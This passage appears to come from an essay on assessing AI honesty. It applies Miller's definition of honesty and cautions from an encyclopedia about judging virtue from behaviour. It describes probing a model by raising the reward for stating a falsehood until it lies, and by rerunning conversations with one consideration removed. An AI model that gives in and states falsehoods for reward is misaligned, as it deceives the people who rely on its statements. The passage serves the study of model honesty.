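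Miller's definition makes the task a little easier because it rules out only *significant* motives for distortion. An experimenter can raise the reward for stating a falsehood until the model does so, which gives some idea of how strong its commitment is against that reward. If the model never does, any rival motive of that kind is probably too weak to matter. The test doesn't cover temptations that the experimenter did not think to offer.

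Judging people involves the same difficulty. The encyclopedia calls it reckless to attribute a virtue to someone from one action, or even several similar ones, especially without knowing the person's reasons. Miller says that we usually have only behaviour to go on and that no measure of motive is infallible. With a model, researchers can at least repeat the same conversation with one consideration removed, which nobody can do with a witness in court. But we understand far less about which temptations are likely to sway a model than a person, so we also know less about which considerations to remove.
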